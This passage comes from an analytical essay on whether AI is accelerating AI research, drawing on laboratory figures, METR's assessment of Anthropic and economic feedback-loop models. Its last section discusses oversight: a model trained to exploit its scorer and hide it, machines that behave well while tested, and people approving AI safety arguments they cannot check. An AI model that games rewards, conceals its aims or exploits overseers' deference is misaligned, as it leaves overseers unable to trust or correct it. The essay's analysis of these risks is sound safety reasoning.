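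Zhang and colleagues still conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve. They class almost all current systems as "weak" self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework and brings diminishing returns. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, that framework includes the tests used to select which changes to keep.

Its successors have tried to improve how the system chooses agents. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants will do, because the agent with the best score today may not be the best one to develop further. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) develops the evaluators alongside the agents, for a limited period at a time so that the standard of success doesn't keep shifting. If this works, evaluation would be less fixed, but progress would be harder to judge because higher scores could come from better agents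 or easier tests.

A model that learns from its own output can even get worse. Zhang and colleagues describe "model collapse", in which each generation of models trains on text that earlier generations produced, and the variety of their output shrinks. Even a small proportion of such text can cause it. Coding agents are less exposed to this because running a program gives them information that didn't come from a model.

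### A whole project with a fixed score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents carried out a complete research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. They then measured how much of that gap the strong model recovered when it learned from the weak supervisor instead. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents recovered 97%.

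The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. Together they worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours as they did, though that matters less because the agents' hours cost so little. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

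AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and these agents all had a number to improve and a quick way to check whether a change had helped. Claude has the same advantage in Anthropic's routine test of speeding up training code. Its average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times within a year, but Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that engineers have already tuned has much less room for improvement, so AlphaEvolve's 1% is probably a better guide to what one such improvement is worth in practice.

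### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in its June essay and in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Its own staff or models made most of the judgements behind those figures.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Who or what judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, from low single digits before February 2025 | Software that attributes each line |
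| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | A count of lines |
| Output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with no AI | About 4 times (median answer) | 130 research staff, in March 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Claude |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher who took a wrong turn | 64% in April 2026, from 51% for the best model of November 2025 | Claude |
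| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, from under 1% in February | Claude |

The 80% covers only code that engineers merged into production. Anthropic thinks it is an underestimate, because the software misses some of Claude's lines and the other 20% includes code that other programs generated automatically. Its executives have put the share at 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code.

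The figure on next steps comes from comparing the models' suggestions with choices that Anthropic already knew to be poor. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed each model the session up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the same Claude rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time.

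The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher by August, and none had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* adds that an AL5 system would have to spot a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without people.

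To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and Slack messages of July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the level. The second Claude guards against careless mistakes by the first, but not against a bias they share.

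The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If many tasks were near the top of AL3 in February, a moderate improvement in the models could have moved them all to AL4 at about the same time. The index measures who does the work on a task, so a task can score AL4 even if it makes no difference to the next model.

OpenAI has defined a milestone instead of an index. The milestone is an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached this milestone by its own measurements. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people still intervened in over half of the successful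 tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition seems to fall between AL3 and AL4, so the two companies may be at a similar stage.

### Why a share of code is not a share of progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of each project writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI did all the coding instantly, each project would still take half as long as before, so research would go only twice as fast, and better coding models couldn't speed it up further.

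The same example makes it hard to interpret the eightfold rise in code per engineer. If each project needs as much code as before, a researcher who finishes twice as many projects produces twice as much code. An eightfold rise would then require coding to have originally taken up at least seven-eighths of researchers' time. Otherwise, the extra code is going into longer programs or into projects that nobody would have started without AI. Thomas Kwa, of METR, nevertheless uses the eightfold figure to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. He notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

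Anthropic accepts that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and one of its own examples helps explain why. In April 2026 Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic also says the work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so Claude did not save the company four years of staff time.

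Hours of work are no better a measure. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents' working hours overtook those of staff in March 2026, but the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people to respond. Setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, so some of the time AI saved went into managing it.

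Anthropic has responded to the objection that people still do the part that matters. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is good at. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up the field a great deal without ever learning to choose good problems. This is a plausible account of how AI has advanced, but these experiments also take computing time, and having Claude plan them doesn't reduce it.

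A better measure would be the share of technical advances that AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the figures that companies could collect and safely publish. Until companies publish it, outsiders have to look for the effect of AI's research work in how fast the models improve.

### Can agents do research without a fixed score?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

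Two projects is a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. But the result fits the rest of the evidence. The agents succeeded at work they could check by running it and failed when an expert had to judge the quality of the research.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam concluded that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat while scores on many standard benchmarks were still climbing. The flat results could have a mundane cause, such as faulty tasks that no model could pass. But if Naam's reading is right, gains on benchmarks are not carrying over fully to the research that recursive self-improvement depends on.

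### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are the most widely quoted evidence that AI can handle longer tasks. They measure how long a task takes a person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Anthropic's June essay says this was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The essay also says the time it takes for the horizon to double across the industry has fallen from seven months to about four.

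Those three models are too few to show the trend. The horizon doubled about every 2.7 months from the first to the second, and every four months from the second to the third. Taken alone, they would suggest that progress had slowed.

A model with a 12-hour horizon also fails half of the 12-hour tasks. Somebody has to notice the failures, which is harder when an experiment gives a plausible wrong answer than when a program crashes. METR has also been running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. It could say only that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

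Time horizons are good evidence that AI can do more of the work in AI research, though they became less precise just as the question became more pressing. We can't use them to measure how much each model contributed to the improvement in the next one.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from August to October, with access to unreleased models' scores and to data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews, and that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment.

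METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

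Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the speedup was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also thought that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most.

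The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the result depends on unreleased models. The released models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos, with Anthropic's pace otherwise unchanged. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. They do make it less likely, but a year of data may be too little to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a run of good results.

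METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. With METR's low estimate of a 1.3-times speedup, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.24 times as fast.

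This helps reconcile METR's finding with Anthropic's statements. In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, reported no sustained doubling of pace that Anthropic could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. A total speedup of 2 times and an AI contribution of 1.8 times would fit both documents. The card for a later model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reported 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it included newer models.

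Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

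The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, people with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because a person who finishes tasks 12 times as fast doesn't make the whole company 12 times as fast. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had similarly objected to the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such things.

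Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but the secrecy means that the best estimate of AI's contribution is a judgement by a few people who saw the data, and METR reports that they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it.

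Even if METR is right that the pace has increased, a pace can double once and then stay the same. Whether it keeps rising depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

### How many iterations have there been?

Nobody has documented a complete iteration in which an AI model mainly designed its successor. METR found that people at Anthropic used AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

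The Darwin Gödel Machine has been through several iterations, but only its scaffold changed. Claude has also been through several iterations in the looser sense that fits Asimov's story, where people do the designing with the machine's help. These are hard to count because some models were trained so close together that each may have contributed almost nothing to the next. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

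## Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

AI is already helping to improve AI, but a feedback loop can exist and still fade. Suppose an improvement worth 10 points of research ability leads to another worth 5 points in the next development cycle, then one worth 2.5, and so on. The total gain levels off at 20 points. If each improvement instead led to one 10% larger, the total would keep growing.

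Burtsev separates these two cases with a reproduction number, the name epidemiologists give to the number of people each infected person infects. In his model:

Reproduction number = share of the gain that survives development × boost to research ÷ added difficulty

Suppose a better model could raise research productivity by 3%, but the laboratory loses half of that gain because it can't review and test the extra work quickly enough. If the same advance makes the next one 2% harder to achieve, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2, or 0.75. Gains build on each other when this number is above one, but here it is below one, so they fade.

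A fading feedback loop can still make a large difference. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, which uses illustrative numbers, the reproduction number never reaches one, yet feedback brings a very advanced level of AI forward from year 96 to year 74. In his basic model, hiring staff or buying chips speeds up research but doesn't change the reproduction number.

Economists ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or computing hardware. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. AI could go through ten iterations without it, since companies can keep hiring people and buying chips. But if the loop can sustain itself, a shortage of money, chips or staff won't be enough to slow it down.

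### What can hold the loop back

Some research tasks may remain beyond AI, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing. People would then have to do those tasks, and their pace would limit progress however quickly AI did the rest. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this limit. But they add that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

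Experiments also need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If the number of AI researchers grew but the number of chips didn't, each researcher would have less compute for testing ideas.

The AI researchers also run on chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company could run at least the equivalent of millions of top researchers. But running more AI may not produce much more progress. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, then made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns to human labour declined much less. The agents' results came from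 a single run, so they are only weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

Compute for training the final model could also be a limit, because many improvements in algorithms only help in large training runs. Tadepalli reports work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. If training compute stopped growing, AI might keep inventing methods that need more compute than anyone has.

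Cunningham and colleagues offer a less pessimistic reading. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

Data is the remaining constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own successful attempts. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an agent can change a training program and see what happens. Biology often requires slower and more expensive tests in the physical world.

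The loop could therefore speed up progress in some abilities but not others. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help improve algorithms "narrow" and those that matter to the wider economy "broad". If only narrow abilities accelerated, a machine might be far better than people at optimizing code and still be mediocre at running a business.

A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will probably be much better at some parts of the work than others.

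### Can researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

Whether experiments limit the loop depends on whether extra researchers can compensate for scarce compute, perhaps by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024.

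They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity above 1 means researchers and compute can largely replace each other. Enough AI researchers could then keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, provided ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

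If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They find that implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Two versions of the calculation gave opposite results. With all research compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, so they looked like good substitutes. With the input measured as the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

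The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper while the largest models grew even faster. As the price of a calculation fell, laboratories spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on wages, which looks like replacing people with compute. But the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, they spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

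Which version is right depends on how well researchers can predict a large model's behavior from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of the full scale is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion. To avoid the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

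The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory can run never changes, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also insecure, since in one of their checks, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1.

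### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid modelling every bottleneck separately. They treat the loop as a chain of elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying them gives the strength of the loop, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above one:

Returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

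They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and put its response to efficiency at 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The middle term is unknown, but it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, for the loop to sustain itself.

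Doubling research effort makes AI twice as efficient, which adds 4.5 points. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort again, which requires each point to raise it by about 15%, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to sustain the loop, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

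Cunningham and colleagues compare the threshold with the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over the whole period.

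Even 9% is probably too high. Staff estimated their own gains, and the fourfold figure is for a different model from the one that scored 16 points higher. Research also needs compute, not just people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people's productivity is given a weight of one third in total research effort, a fourfold gain in it raises total effort by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per point.

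But an average since early 2025 could hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think each extra point now helps researchers more than it used to, just as the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Taken literally, the doubling in Anthropic's Slack polls between Mythos 5 and a later model would pass the threshold if the later model scored less than 4.5 points higher, but those polls are very weak evidence.

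The 15% is also uncertain because it depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. The table shows how the threshold changes if research inputs still triple each year but efficiency grows at other published rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.4 | 42% |
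| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining (the figure behind the 15%) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All of model development | 2.1 | 7% |

*Calculated from growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues list.*

With the highest estimate, the threshold drops below 9%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research inputs may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs are growing faster without a matching rise in efficiency, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

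Burtsev notes that his condition has much the same form. In both models, AI's boost to research has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Burtsev doesn't estimate his reproduction number, but he adds that a laboratory's own number may not show whether the whole industry has passed the threshold. Suppose each of two laboratories gets back 0.8 of every gain through its own research, and another 0.3 through the other's published ideas, tools or departing staff. Each would be below the threshold alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

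### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli builds his model from individual research tasks because he doubts that any number of weak researchers can replace a strong one. He distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both rise fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but people still slow down the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the chips can't run any more artificial researchers than before, so each task gets fewer of them.

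Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output for any level of capability. With unlimited compute for running AI, output can rise to at most this multiple of what people could produce alone:

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how easily a laboratory can make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another. He uses σ = 0.61, which makes the exponent about −2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.56), or about 6 times. If it can do 90%, the ceiling is 0.1^(−2.56), or about 370 times.

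| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 | about 13,000 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 | about 760,000 |

*Highest possible research output, as a multiple of what people could produce alone.*

When σ is zero, a laboratory needs every task in fixed proportions. Automating half the work then only doubles its output, as in the earlier example of a researcher who spends half of each project coding. A higher σ lets the laboratory rely more on the tasks AI does well. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of automation in the whole economy and says that no estimate exists for AI research. His simulations use values from 0 to 0.83, which put the ceiling at 90% automation anywhere from tenfold to several hundred thousandfold.

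Without unlimited compute, research output may be far below the ceiling, which is 370 times what the staff could do alone when 90% of tasks are automated. Output can't exceed what the combined labour of people and AI allows, so if AI supplies nine times as much labour as the staff, output can be at most ten times what the staff could do alone. The laboratory would need much more efficient AI to reach 370 times.

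Tadepalli expresses both conditions as a requirement that returns to research exceed one. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency. Doubling cumulative research effort would therefore raise the capability ceiling about elevenfold but make AI only about 2.1 times as efficient. On these estimates, efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

He gets the capability figure from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

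That last step rests on very little data. Only 15 of the tasks he used took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can last for months. If long projects make up more of AI research than these tasks suggest, AI will automate the remaining work more slowly. But his estimate has some room for error, since replacing this figure with the lowest in his range would still leave returns of about 1.4 if nothing else changed.

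The efficiency returns are only slightly above the threshold, and a fall of about 6% would bring them down to it. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and gets about 2.5-fold. Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, slightly slower than efficiency.

To see how much this uncertainty matters, he ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency didn't, and in 7% efficiency did but capability didn't. Neither condition held in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability of an explosion.

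His model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, since the only compute it includes is what AI researchers run on. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, a shortage of experiments could stop many of the simulated explosions. The model could also miss some routes to an explosion, because it never reaches full automation and has no separate role for AI with better research judgement than any person.

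### Why the two results differ

The two calibrations start from similar returns for efficiency, 1 and 1.07, so those returns aren't the main reason for their different conclusions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, using what staff say about how much AI helps them. Tadepalli asks whether acceleration would eventually sustain itself if past trends in capability and efficiency continued. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough later.

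Tadepalli's ceiling formula gives one reason the loop might strengthen. With σ at 0.61, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 10% to 20% raises the ceiling by about 35%. Increasing it from 80% to 90% raises the ceiling almost sixfold, because it halves the work that only people can do. The same ten-point increase may therefore add much more to research later on, if the laboratory has enough compute to use it.

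Chan and colleagues get a more dramatic result by starting from full automation. Using returns of 1.2 to 1.9 from research by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if those returns lasted and no other bottleneck appeared. They think today's gains are still below the threshold but likely approaching it.

Better measurements of efficiency would do the most to narrow the disagreement. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues would need the same kind of information to revise their 15% threshold, but outsiders have little reliable data on the compute used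 to train models since 2024.

A company could test whether the loop has already passed that threshold by randomly assigning older and newer models to research teams and comparing what the teams achieve. The results would replace the self-reports behind the 9% figure. The comparison would have to measure completed research rather than the amount of code, and include the time teams spent waiting for experiments.

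A separate experiment could vary the number of researchers and the amount of compute each team gets, which would show whether more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents as the extra researchers. A company could more cheaply ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If most said that extra staff would achieve little without extra compute, a large population of AI researchers would probably run into the same limit.

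## Could people still understand and check the later machines?

People could probably still check many of a later machine's answers after they had stopped understanding how it worked. They would find it much harder to check its aims, or its judgement on questions where nobody can test the answer. Both difficulties are relevant to premise 4, that human understanding grows more slowly than the machines do, and premise 5, that people can't catch up by using the earlier machines.

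Checking an answer, understanding a design and predicting behaviour are separate abilities. Anyone can check a machine's factoring of a number by multiplying the factors, without knowing how the machine found them. Understanding a design means knowing why it works, well enough to tell what a change would do. Predicting behaviour means knowing what the machine will do in untested situations. A chess player can predict that a program will win without being able to explain its moves. The game theorist and AI researcher Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines an alien that can predict the result of any experiment in Newtonian mechanics but has so little feel for the subject that it could never think of the wheel. Silver, in Asimov's story, doesn't separate these abilities when he says that no human could check the Machines.

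### Checking proofs

A proof can be very hard to find and much easier to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, with results from an internal model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In September, OpenAI had announced a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. According to OpenAI's timings, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

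Lean is a good counterexample to premise 5. Its proof checker is a fairly small program that people can inspect, and it applies the same rules to every proof. The tenth machine might find proofs that no person or earlier machine could have found, and the same checker could still confirm them.

About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 more, though Leech and colleagues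 consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

Even a complete Lean proof shows only that a formal statement follows from formal definitions. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem, because one wrong definition could result in a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release that nobody had yet done this check.

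That work takes experts, and there were many manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts.

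People can also confirm that a proof is correct without understanding it. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, thought some of the texts were so bad that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Better writing might solve some of this. People had already edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function for readability.

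*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which accompanied an earlier set of OpenAI results, says that the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that they take responsibility for the correctness of arguments the model generated. That promise is reasonable in mathematics because Lean can check the proofs, but a company could not make it in the same way for a machine's decisions about steel production.

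The manuscripts also don't help much in predicting which problems the model will solve next. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 it published, or about 6% of the total. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that OpenAI should also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Mathematicians would need those to work out what kinds of problem the model fails on.

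### Aims and judgement

Lean works because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good aim. A programmer can prove that a program never writes to a certain file, but no one knows how to express "serves human interests" in Lean.

Testing a machine's behaviour gives one-sided evidence about its aims. A harmful action may expose a bad aim, but a long record of good behaviour doesn't rule one out, because we would expect the same record from a machine with a bad aim that had something to gain by behaving well. Calvin made a similar point about Byerley. A capable machine may also be able to tell a test from ordinary use, and then more tests of the same kind would add very little evidence.

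Investigators can do better if they can examine more than a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. Three found the hidden aim, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. This is encouraging, but the training data contained strong clues because people had put the aim there. An aim that emerged by accident over several generations might not leave such clues.

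A machine's advice can be hard to check even if its aims are good. If it recommends an economic policy, the results may take years to appear, and nobody can see what would have happened under a different policy. People then have to assess the machine's reasons. Conitzer doubts that they would often disagree with it. His example is a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people asked to approve each step of recursive self-improvement may rely on the AI's argument that a step is safe and approve it without understanding it.

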